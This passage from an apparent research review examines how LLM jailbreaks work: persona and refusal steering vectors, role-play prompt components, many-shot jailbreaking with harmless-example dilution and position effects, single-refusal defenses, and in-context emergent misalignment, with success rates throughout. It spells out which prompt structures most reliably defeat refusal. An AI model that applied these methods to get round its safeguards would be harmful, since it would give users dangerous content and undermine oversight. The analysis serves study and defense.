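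The failed attempt to restore refusal at layer 14 is harder to interpret. Judges flagged 96% of Llama's answers there as harmful, but the answers averaged only 0.01 on a 0-to-3 scale of how much useful harmful information they contained. Llama was therefore not really helping with the requests, and adding two vectors may have disrupted its output. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding refusal early may cause a separate kind of failure, and they base their main claim on the removal tests.

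They also argue that the compliant vector does not simply cancel the refusal signal, because its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But cancellation also depends on how strongly they steered. For example, adding a vector of length 30 with a cosine of −0.28 would lower the projection on the refusal direction by 8.4, which would remove most of it if it were normally 10. Measuring the projection before and after steering would show how much of the effect is cancellation.

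### Is "compliant" a character?

A more basic problem is that the compliant vector may represent little more than willingness to answer. Zhong and Li built it from positive prompts that told the model to answer every question completely and never to substitute warnings or refusals, and negative prompts that told it to refuse, withhold information and deflect. The finding that the vector controls refusal may therefore be close to a restatement of how they built it.

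There was some separation between the two. A cosine of −0.18 or −0.28 is far from the −1 that exact opposites would have. The compliant vector was also nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, tilting slightly toward the Assistant. So steering toward compliance did not move the model away from its default persona the way playing a ghost or a demon does.

Zhong and Li did not test whether the compliant vector changes the model's character on other topics. They asked the steered models 50 harmless questions, such as what the capital of France is, and every answer was coherent, but a malicious model could answer these coherently too.

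Beckmann and Butlin describe a measurement that could settle whether steering a model toward compliance suppresses the Assistant's refusals or produces a new character. Other researchers found a direction inside the model that tracks how strongly it favors a task. In the default Assistant, this direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email. When the model takes on an evil persona, the same direction responds strongly to phishing. If a model steered toward compliance wrote the phishing email while the direction still responded weakly, the model would look like the Assistant with its refusals suppressed. A strong response would be much better evidence of a new character.

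### The same persona, prompted and steered

A persona vector can also have effects that people wouldn't expect from its name. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) defined 25 personas by their levels of the Big Five traits. They gave each persona to the same models in different ways, including a system prompt of about 50 words and steering with vectors for the traits. They then asked the models roughly 380 harmful questions and used a safety classifier to count unsafe answers.

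Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when a prompt described a highly conscientious and agreeable persona, but 81.8% of the time when the model was steered toward those traits. That was the highest rate for any steered persona, including one that combined the Dark Triad traits. For the persona with low conscientiousness, steering produced fewer unsafe answers than prompting (29.5% versus 41.4%).

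Stronger steering doesn't explain the gap. In a separate test, Li and colleagues adjusted the steering so that the persona was about as noticeable on harmless questions as when they prompted for it, and the gap remained. The ranking of personas also stayed inverted at a quarter of the original steering strength. They read a sample of the conscientious persona's unsafe answers and found them coherent and relevant.

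Their explanation is that, in Llama, the conscientiousness direction pointed away from refusal more strongly than any other trait's did, so steering toward conscientiousness also weakened refusal. They don't say why the two are opposed. One possibility is that the conscientiousness vector includes some of the willingness to answer that Zhong and Li measured, since a conscientious person finishes the tasks they are given. Prompting with and without example dialogues produced similar activations (cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92), but prompting and steering produced much less similar ones (0.11 to 0.20).

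The two methods therefore put the model in very different internal states, even when both are meant to produce the same persona. This limits what Zhong and Li's result implies about prompts. Steering along the compliant vector suppresses refusal, but a prompt that makes the model behave like a compliant person might barely move its internal state along that vector.

Llama also appears unusually sensitive to steering. Averaged over the personas, it gave unsafe answers 62% of the time when steered and 17% when prompted, compared with 11% and 32% for Gemma 3 27B and 4% and 29% for Qwen3.5 27B. The reversal for the conscientious persona did recur in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, where steering toward that persona produced unsafe answers 60% of the time, compared with 29% for a neutral persona. A second reasoning model of the same size showed no clear reversal.

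### Which part of a role-play prompt matters?

Role-play jailbreaks use prompts rather than activation steering, and those prompts do more than assign a character. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* uses four role-play prompts written for the study, each divided into a persona, a scenario containing the request, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. The personas are professionals such as analysts, not villains. The paper tests every combination of these parts on 457 harmful requests with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives averages over the three models and four prompts.

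| Parts added to the request | Harmful compliance (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
| Instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

The persona alone added less than 4 points. If the effects of the three parts were additive, using all of them together would produce about 36% harmful compliance. The actual figure is more than twice that, so most of the effect comes from combining them. The persona matters much more when there is a scenario for it to act in, but the scenario and instructions produce 65.8% compliance without any persona.

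These results count against the idea that the model stops refusing because a prompt names a character, but they don't rule out a change of persona. A scenario can imply a speaker without describing one, and instructions to leave out warnings imply a speaker who doesn't give them. Naming a villain might also have a larger effect than naming an analyst.

The study also compared the models' activations for each harmful request with those for a harmless request that the researchers wrote on the same topic and in the same form. It measured how much of the difference remained under role-play, on a scale where 1 means that the original difference is fully intact. When role-play overcame refusal, the difference was still 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request. At the tokens just before the answer, it was only 0.09 to 0.14, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 when the model still refused.

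So the model continued to represent the request as harmful, but little of that difference remained where the answer began. This resembles Zhong and Li's conclusion, except that they located the block at a depth in the network, whereas this study located the loss at a position in the text. Its figures come from the last quarter of the layers, so they don't show whether a full refusal signal formed at the same position in earlier layers and then faded.

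Next, the researchers reversed the average internal change that each part of the prompt had caused. With the scenario and instructions present but no persona, undoing the scenario's effect lowered harmful compliance by 55 points in Llama, 72 in Gemma, 37 in Qwen2.5 and 13 in a fourth model, Qwen3 14B. Undoing the persona's effect in the full prompt lowered harmful compliance by 16 points in Gemma, 4 in Llama and not at all in the two Qwen models.

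The edits that undid the scenario's effect also increased refusals of harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma, so part of the apparent improvement was indiscriminate refusal. In Llama, the researchers traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads in one layer. Replacing those heads' output with their output from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56 points. The researchers then tested whether the heads distinguish acting out an activity from analyzing it, but the results changed with the wording of the instructions, so it remains unclear what the heads respond to.

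### The model's picture of the user

A prompt can also change who the model appears to be talking to. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 13B, now an old model. They built directions for user traits, such as selfishness, and used them to steer the model while it responded to 100 indirectly worded harmful requests. The model answered 39% of the requests without steering, 53% when they subtracted the selfish direction, and 23% when they added it.

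Subtracting a direction for refusal raised the rate only to 42%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that changing the perceived user was more effective than acting on refusal directly, but their refusal direction was weak. They built it from yes-or-no questions about whether to respond, and it did no better than their control direction, for a user who prefers coffee to tea, which raised the rate to 45%. With only 100 requests, differences of a few points could easily be chance. By contrast, removing Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction nearly eliminated refusals in a later Llama model.

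The effect of the selfish direction is large enough to take more seriously. To explain it, Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied the steered activations into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. When they had subtracted the selfish direction, the model described innocent motives. For instance, it said a request for misinformation about a current event was for a fictional study meant to encourage critical thinking.

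A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing by misleading it about the user, without changing the model's own character. The careful Assistant might explain lock-picking to someone it mistakes for a locksmith, yet be just as kind to a lonely person as before. Activation along a persona vector for callousness should therefore barely change.

### Removing the persona during a jailbreak

If character controls refusal, changing a model's character can cause a jailbreak, but not every jailbreak necessarily works this way. To test whether a real jailbreak does, researchers could remove the change in persona and see whether refusal returns.

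*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests role-play attacks on Falcon-Mamba 7B, a non-transformer model. The attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time when the persona direction was suppressed, 38.0% when the refusal direction was strengthened, and 17.5% when both were done. Suppressing the persona direction therefore helped only when the refusal direction was also strengthened. In Mistral 7B, a transformer, the same combination lowered the success rate from 86.0% to 51.0%.

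The persona direction in that study was also very different from Zhong and Li's. In Llama-3.1-8B, it had a cosine similarity of +0.65 with refusal, whereas their compliant vector had −0.18. Removing a direction that overlaps so much with refusal could weaken refusal instead of restoring it. Results about one study's persona direction therefore may not apply to another's, even in the same model.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) provides evidence that persona prompts work through refusal. It tested borderline requests under different persona instructions. Removing the refusal direction raised compliance from 75% to 100% in an OLMo model, from 90% to 100% in a Qwen model and from 70% to 95% in a Llama model. In OLMo, the differences between personas almost vanished. We would expect this if the personas had affected compliance by making refusal more or less likely,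 but differences with any other cause would also disappear once the model complied with everything.

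## Long prompts full of harmful examples

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the question they want answered. The prompt shows a character through examples, without describing it or instructing the model to adopt it. If the model complies, it may have picked up a rule that harmful questions should be answered, or it may have inferred that it is a different sort of assistant.

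The attack became practical during 2023, when the longest text a model could read grew from the length of an essay to that of several novels. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now old. A model without safety training wrote hundreds of harmful questions and compliant answers, which were shuffled and laid out as earlier turns of a conversation. After one example, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 0.4% of requests about deception. The rate rose to 6% after 16 examples, 37% after 64 and 73% after 205. For requests for violent or hateful content, the rate after 205 examples was only 39%.

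### The power law

Success rates reveal little while an attack almost always fails, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability P that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. On average, it followed a power law:

−log P = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C reflects how unlikely the answer is at the start, α is how quickly added examples make it more likely, and K is the floor for −log P. Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. Then −log P halves each time the number of examples quadruples. With one example, −log P is 8, so P is about 0.03%. With 16 examples it is 2, and P is 14%. With 64 it is 1 (37%), and with 256 it is 0.5 (61%).

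Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. They suggest that the attack uses ordinary in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models picked up the harmful behavior faster. The in-context learning explanation doesn't favor either view of jailbreaks, because a model can learn a rule or a role from examples.

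General safety training raised C but did not change α. In the invented case, doubling C to 16 means the attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach a probability of 37%. Training on the attack itself, with up to ten examples per prompt, had the same limited effect.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, had more success with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that contained up to 65 examples and ended in a proper refusal. The curve became much flatter, and jailbreaks with up to 48 examples almost never worked. Their training attacks were much longer than the earlier ones, which may explain the difference.

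### Examples from a different category

An attacker may have no examples of the harmful answer they want, so Anil and colleagues tested whether examples from other categories would get a model to answer questions about deception. Examples about discrimination alone did not work, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself. For most other target categories, leaving out matching examples weakened the attack, though the attack still grew stronger as the prompt got longer. They suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could become a universal jailbreak.

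More varied examples also made jailbreaks more successful in newer models. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, spread a fixed number of harmful examples over one to eight categories. With text prompts, using more categories raised the success rate from 26% to 42% in GPT-5.4 and from 28% to 44% in Gemini 3.5. They also altered the examples to make them more adversarial, so the absolute rates don't measure the effect of plain examples.

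In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models by putting up to 128,000 tokens of different material before 50 harmful questions. They found no consistent benefit from variety, and the length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples in it. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless placeholder text.

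If placeholder text works, the attack can't depend entirely on what the examples show about the assistant. But the main experiments also opened with an instruction that gave the model a malicious secret role, and the models mostly resisted when the instruction was safe. The placeholder text may have weakened the effect of safety training while the instruction supplied the harmful behavior, which would make these prompts closer to long role-play jailbreaks. As for variety, Kim and colleagues point out that they used public examples, whereas the earlier study generated new ones. Models may be less affected by harmful text that resembles what they have already seen.

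### Evidence for a hidden mode

Marks and colleagues treat the examples as evidence about who the Assistant is. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, had already given this kind of account an equation that researchers can fit to data. They suppose that the model weighs one concept, such as a psychopathic persona, against everything else. If the concept has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. Log-odds are convenient because separate pieces of evidence simply add up:

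log-odds = b + γNˢ + am

The first term, b, is the prior, how likely the concept was before any examples. N is the number of examples, γ is their strength, and s is an exponent below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before. In the last term, m is how strongly the researcher steers the model toward the persona, and a is how much that steering affects the result.

Suppose b is −6, γ is 0.75 and s is 0.5, with no steering. The persona starts with a probability of about 0.2%. After 16 examples, the log-odds are −6 + 0.75 × 4 = −3, which is a probability of 5%. After 64 examples the log-odds are 0, or 50%, and after 144 they are 3, or 95%. Most of the change happens in the middle, even though the evidence builds up smoothly. If steering adds 3 to the log-odds, the persona reaches 50% after only 16 examples, because 3 + 3 cancels the −6.

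Bigelow and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say certain things, using the three Dark Triad traits and two nihilistic outlooks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted the number of examples needed to reach 50%, with a correlation of 0.97.

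This is good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add together, but weaker evidence that the model is weighing up characters. Each experiment allowed only two possibilities, the trait or its absence, and assumed that the answer directly reflects the model's belief. A model that had learned only which answer to give would fit the same curve.

Testing the account more directly is hard. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses small models trained on data from a known hidden process, so an ideally trained model would follow the Bayesian calculation exactly. Nobody has such a description of a chat model's training data. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) follows up the persona experiments by reading the belief from the model's activations rather than its answers, but notes that a pretrained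 model has no known prior over personas to check the result against.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar equation with one safe mode and one harmful mode. To check whether two modes are enough, they collected Qwen3-VL-8B's activations under different sets of examples and clustered them. Two clusters fit the data better than one, three or four. These clusters could correspond to two characters, or just as well to answering and refusing.

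### A narrow rule or a broad character

Describing the model as having a single harmful mode combines two different possibilities. The model might learn a narrow rule, to answer harmful questions in this conversation, and otherwise remain the same careful Assistant. Or it might infer a malicious character who would also mistreat a lonely person.

Suppose the narrow rule starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the malicious character with 1 in 10,000, and the careful Assistant without the rule with nearly all the rest. Suppose each harmful example is twice as likely under either alternative as under the careful Assistant. Each example then adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds of each alternative against the careful Assistant. After ten examples, the probabilities are about 47% for the careful Assistant, 48% for the narrow rule and 5% for the malicious character. After 20, they are about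 0.1%, 91% and 9%.

The narrow rule started out ten times as likely as the malicious character, and it remains so after the 20 examples because both predict them equally well. If we swap the two starting probabilities, the same examples leave the malicious character at 91%. So a jailbreak that looks identical on harmful questions could be local in one model and global in another, depending on each model's starting probabilities.

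Other examples could distinguish the narrow rule from the malicious character. If the careful Assistant would answer a harmless question kindly 95% of the time and the malicious character 50% of the time, each kind answer would make the narrow rule 1.9 times more likely relative to the malicious character. Four kind answers would raise its advantage from a factor of 10 to about 130.

The choice of questions could also be evidence. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) studies a game in which the player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 and guesses the rule behind them. Given 2 and 8, the rule could be even numbers or powers of 2. There are 50 even numbers in that range but only six powers of 2, counting from 2 to 64. If someone picked the examples at random from the numbers that fit the rule, 2 and 8 would be (50/6)², or about 69, times as likely under powers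 of 2 as under even numbers. Favoring the more specific rule for this reason is called the size principle.

The size principle could explain why the discrimination examples failed. If the rule were that the assistant answers all harmful questions, it would be a strange coincidence for every example to concern discrimination. A rule about discrimination alone explains the examples better, and it implies nothing about deception. But this explanation requires the model to treat the questions as samples from the rule. In a chat, the user chooses the questions, and a user's interest in one subject is weak evidence of what the assistant would refuse.

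Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit of variety differently. In their equation, similar examples add less evidence because they partly repeat each other. But repetition alone doesn't explain the results from Claude 2.0. When the examples and the final question came from the same distribution, the model gave harmful answers to 68% of questions about discrimination after 205 examples. Such examples therefore provided plenty of evidence, but it apparently didn't apply to deception. The model seems to have learned something even narrower than "harmful questions get answered here", at least until the examples became more varied.

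### Adding harmless examples

If the examples in a prompt teach the model only that the assistant says yes, examples of helpful answers to ordinary questions should weaken refusal too. Dai and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* by mixing examples of helpful answers to harmful requests with examples of helpful answers to ordinary chat requests.

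Harmful compliance might depend on the total number of examples, on only the number of harmful ones, or on both numbers separately. In the last case, harmless examples could either add to the effect of the harmful ones or dilute it.

Dai and Patel tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-3.1-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. They took 1,404 harmful queries from three benchmarks and ran each one twice per condition, with different random examples each time. They presented the examples as earlier turns of the conversation, normally with the harmless ones first. An automatic judge identified refusals, and all other answers counted as compliance.

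They first fixed the total number of examples, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compliance generally rose with the harmful share at every total, so the number of helpful answers alone does not explain it. GPT-OSS rarely complied, but the harmful share made a small, statistically detectable difference in longer prompts.

Next, they fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They fitted the results with

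log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)

where H is the number of harmful examples and B the number of harmless ones. A negative β₂ means dilution. The last column below applies the formula, with natural logarithms, to an imaginary case in which the model complies half the time and someone then adds 32 harmless examples.

| Model | β₂ | Effect of harmless examples | 50% compliance becomes |
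|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Lower compliance | 35% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Lower compliance | 33% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | Not significant | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slightly higher compliance | 53% |

The effects in Llama and Gemma are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect in GPT-OSS is tiny, with a p-value of 0.011. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to withstand long runs of harmful examples but not mixtures.

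### Preference training and order

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from different stages of training, so Dai and Patel could check when its response to harmless examples developed. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092. In the imaginary case, 32 harmless examples would raise compliance from 50% to 58%. The effect disappeared after the next stage, preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but did not bring the effect back.

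The earlier version of OLMo behaved as if helpfulness and willingness to answer harmful questions were partly the same thing. Preference training seems to have separated them, although the evidence comes from one model and doesn't show whether the method or the data made the difference. After this training, harmless examples no longer made OLMo less safe, but they didn't make it safer either, so it didn't show the dilution found in Llama and Gemma.

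The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, all the susceptible models complied most when the harmful ones came last, just before the final question, and least when they came first or sat between two blocks of harmless ones. Compliance was higher with the harmful examples last than with them first, by 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo.

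A simple Bayesian account doesn't predict that later examples have more influence. The version in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) assumes that the examples are independent once the hidden concept is known, so it multiplies their probabilities and their order has no effect. A more flexible account could let the character change during the conversation, which would make recent behavior a better guide to the current character. But the greater influence of later examples could also come from a general tendency to give more weight to nearby text.

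In another experiment, Dai and Patel started every example answer with the same phrase to see whether the models copied it. When the phrase was "Sure I can help with that!", Llama began 51.5% of its refusals with it. Gemma used it in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. So Llama can copy the form of the examples without copying their compliance, while Gemma rarely copies the form unless it also complies.

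The earlier explanation of meaningless attack strings was that a compliant opening leads the model to infer that the Assistant is complying. The Llama result also complicates this explanation, because Llama often wrote such an opening and then refused. However, every example in this prompt, including the harmless ones, began with the same phrase, so the phrase carried almost no information about whether a harmful answer would follow.

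### Does dilution show that the model infers a persona?

Dai and Patel suggest that Llama and Gemma infer a "helpful and harmless" persona from the harmless examples, which then leads them to refuse the harmful question. This would be surprising, since the examples are mostly unrelated to safety and contain no refusals.

It also depends on which characters the model is choosing between. The obliging Assistant from the lock-picking example would answer an ordinary question just as well as the careful one. Helpful answers to ordinary questions therefore don't favor either, and adding more of them shouldn't reduce compliance. They do count against a malicious character, who might have been rude or misleading. So if the persona explanation is right, the harmful examples must have given some weight to a character who would answer harmless questions badly too. The dilution would then be indirect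 evidence of a global shift.

But there are simpler explanations. To study the power law, Anil and colleagues used a toy model in which one attention head averages the summaries of all the examples and passes the result to the rest of the network. Suppose a harmful example contributes 1 and a harmless one 0. With 32 harmful examples the average is 1, and adding 32 harmless ones lowers it to 0.5. The harmful signal gets weaker without the network representing anyone's character.

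The differences between models don't settle whether the averaging explanation or the persona explanation is right. Neither predicted these differences, and both would have to account for the lack of dilution in OLMo. Differences in training could be the reason under either explanation.

Dai and Patel measured only whether the models refused harmful queries. A better test would replace the harmless examples with encyclopedia articles of the same length. If compliance fell just as much, the assistant's conduct in the harmless examples would not be the cause. Another version would keep the harmless questions but make the answers curt and unfriendly. Unfriendly answers should reduce compliance less than friendly ones if the model infers a persona, but there is no reason to expect a difference if it only averages harmful and harmless content.

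Researchers could also vary who appears to be speaking, since examples should reveal most about the Assistant when it seems to have written them. Ackerman and Panickssery removed the special markers that identify the speakers, so the attacker had to imitate them. This alone prevented jailbreaks with the longest attacks on three of their four datasets. But Anil and colleagues found that swapping or renaming the speaker labels, if anything, made the attack more effective. As the conversation went on, the model's activations at the new labels came to resemble those at the usual ones. The model apparently learned which speaker was the assistant, so changing the labels doesn't necessarily stop it from treating the examples as its own past behavior.

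### Examples as temporary training

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a competing explanation, that the examples act like a brief round of fine-tuning. Earlier theoretical work showed that, under certain approximations, a network with examples in its prompt can behave as if it had been trained on them, even though its weights don't change.

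Chen and colleagues put increasing numbers of harmful examples before one harmful question in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared the activation at the last token with those for ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the activation was among those for harmful prompts. It moved steadily as they added more, and with 16 it was among those for harmless prompts.

This is a clear change inside the model, but it may not mean that the model now represents the question as harmless. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt mostly reflect refusal rather than harmfulness.

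The mathematics is less convincing than the measurement. In simplified form, the predicted change in the activation is

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Here gᵢ is the push from example i and η is the size of the training step. The formula divides by the number of examples, N. If every example gives a push of −2 and η is 1, one example moves the activation by 2, and 16 examples move it by 32/16, which is also 2. The formula can explain why the attack grows stronger with more examples only if η increases with N or later examples push harder.

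The training account fits the effect of order better than the simplest Bayesian account, because later training can partly overwrite earlier training. But we can't infer from it how far the change spreads. In Kabir and Tiganj's experiments, different methods of training on harmful requests produced similar compliance but very different side effects. A model could likewise learn either a narrow rule or a new character from temporary training.

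### One safe example at the end

If harmful examples act like training, adding a safe one should weaken their effect. Chen and colleagues built a defense that adds one fixed exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's final question. With 32 harmful examples, the defense cut the attack's success rate on one benchmark from 63.5% to 4.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% in Qwen2.5 7B. In GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from about 10% to between 4% and 5%. With the defense, Llama's rate stayed at or below about 4% even with 256 harmful examples.

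The effect of the safe exchange depended almost entirely on its position. In Llama, the success rate was 58.0% when the same exchange came at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when it came in the middle. Anil and colleagues had found something similar in Claude 2.0, where refusals placed before 205 harmful examples lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%. Warnings both before and after the attack lowered it to 2%. A reminder near the end may therefore be enough, whether or not it takes the form of an example.

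Chen and colleagues say that the safe example moves the activation of the harmful question back to where it was. In models like Llama and Qwen, each token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it, so a safe example that comes after the question can't change the activations at the question's own tokens. It can affect only what follows.

The model was still using the content of the question to decide whether to refuse, rather than simply repeating the refusal it had just read. If it were only repeating, we would expect it to refuse more harmless requests too, but on a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama's refusals rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. Its score in school mathematics also barely changed, falling from 78.1 to 77.8.

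These results are hard to reconcile with a model that has weighed 32 examples equally and settled on a new character. In the earlier log-odds example, 144 harmful examples raised the probability of the harmful persona to 95%, or log-odds of about 3. At the refusal rates from the lock-picking example, 99% for the careful Assistant and 10% for a harmful persona, one refusal would subtract ln 9.9, or about 2.3, leaving log-odds of 0.7 and a probability of 67%. With equal weighting, the refusal would also have the same effect wherever it appeared, but in the experiment, one refusal restored almost all the model's safety if it came last and very little if it came first.

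The shift is therefore shallow, in the sense that a few lines of recent text can reverse it. The model can still refuse after reading hundreds of examples of an assistant that never refuses.

A shallow shift can still be broad. Lu and colleagues' insider trader had been playing a different character, but a few turns later, after some practical questions, it was back in the Assistant's normal range. A model that has just read 200 harmful answers could also be callous toward a lonely person until something prompts it to be careful. The tests with mixed examples and with the safe example would have missed a callous answer, because their final questions were either harmful or harmless ones that checked only for refusals and lost ability.

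## Harmful examples and unrelated questions

In-context emergent misalignment occurs when a few examples of bad conduct in one field, placed in the prompt, make a model answer unrelated, harmless questions badly, with no change to its weights. For example, a model that has just read several pieces of reckless financial advice might give reckless advice to someone who is lonely. That would be more worrying than if it gave reckless advice only about money.

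*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect. One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. After examples of harmful advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro told this person to cut off all communication with friends and family back home. When the same examples appeared as excerpts from other people's writing, Gemini replied that feeling isolated was normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

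### The same advice in two forms

Liu and colleagues used sets of eight harmful answers about either risky finance or extreme sports. One version of the prompt presented the advice as conduct to continue: each answer followed its question, as if an assistant had written it, and the prompt ended with a space for the next reply. The other version presented the same answers, word for word and in the same order, as documents to consult, without the questions.

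The researchers drew ten separate sets of answers for each field and asked Gemini the same 64 questions after each set, which gave 640 answers per version. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence minimum excluded confused text.

After the finance examples, Gemini gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% after the finance documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gaps, calculated before rounding, were 30.0 and 31.6 points. All ten sets produced a gap in both fields, ranging from 11 to 44 points. In a separate test without examples or documents, none of Gemini's 256 answers was misaligned.

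### How unrelated were the questions?

Some of the 64 questions were about making quick money or taking physical risks, so bad answers to them could be a continuation of the original subject. Liu and colleagues therefore removed every question that touched on finance, physical danger, health, illegality or a person in acute distress. They classified the questions without looking at the answers. The remaining 35 covered subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing. On these, Gemini's misalignment rate was 28.6% after finance examples and 1.1% after finance documents. It was 31.4% after sports examples and 1.4% after sports documents.

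Examples produced more misalignment than documents on 21 of the 35 questions for finance and 22 for sports, so the effect did not come from a handful of questions either. The gaps were still about 27 points after Liu and colleagues grouped similar questions to avoid counting near-duplicates several times.

Two people also labelled 320 answers to the original questions without knowing which prompt had produced them, and a third settled their six disagreements. They judged 31.3% of the sampled answers misaligned after finance examples and none after finance documents. For sports, the rates were 26.3% and 1.3%. Human labels help here because automatic judging can be unstable. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one collection of answers with different judges and cut-offs in *Position*, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Such choices can't explain a gap of 30 points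 that human readers also find.

### Text to consult and conduct to continue

Liu and colleagues presented the same eight finance answers to Gemini in eight ways to find out which part of the presentation mattered. They collected 128 responses for each presentation.

| Presentation of the eight harmful answers | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Questions and replies, with a space for the next reply | 37.5 |
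| Documents | 0.0 |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0 |
| Questions and replies, labelled as bad examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and replies, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9 |
| Log, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3 |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0 |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect on Gemini once the advice was labeled as bad or as coming from elsewhere. Documents had produced no misaligned answers, but they produced the most when Gemini was prompted to continue in the same way.

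The request alone might have made the answers worse. To check this, Liu and colleagues used sensible advice on the same subjects, matched in length to the harmful advice, and asked each of the 35 unrelated questions twice.

| Advice in the documents | Request to continue | Finance (%) | Sports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Sensible | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
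| Sensible | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The effect required both harmful advice and a reason to continue it, which statisticians call an interaction. For sports, the request raised misalignment by 52.9 points (from 1.4 to 54.3) with harmful advice and by 0 points with sensible advice, so the interaction is 52.9 − 0 = 52.9 points.

Liu and colleagues ran a more realistic test and found a more local effect. For each question, a search system retrieved eight documents from an equal mixture of harmful and sensible ones. When they prompted Gemini to follow the documents' behavior, unsafe answers rose from 1.0% to 18.8% on finance questions and from 2.6% to 54.5% on sports questions. But on the full set of 64 questions, the finance documents raised misalignment only from 0% to 2.7%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Many of the retrieved documents were sensible,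 which may have limited the spread.

### Earlier replies and tool output

In the main experiment, the examples were in a single user message. Liu and colleagues also placed harmful answers in real earlier turns of a conversation, either as the assistant's replies or as the output of a tool the model had called. They tested Gemini and Grok 4.1 on 35 new questions from sets designed to bring out character traits. Each figure below is the percentage of 105 answers that were misaligned.

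| Model and field | Assistant replies | Assistant replies, with request to continue | Tool output | Tool output, with request to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

With the request, Gemini continued harmful advice from either source, while Grok mostly ignored the advice when it came from a tool. These rates may be too low. One person audited 80 answers from the later experiments, a sample that deliberately included hard cases. The auditor confirmed all 14 answers that the automatic judge had labeled misaligned and found 20 more, all from prompts that pushed the model to continue.

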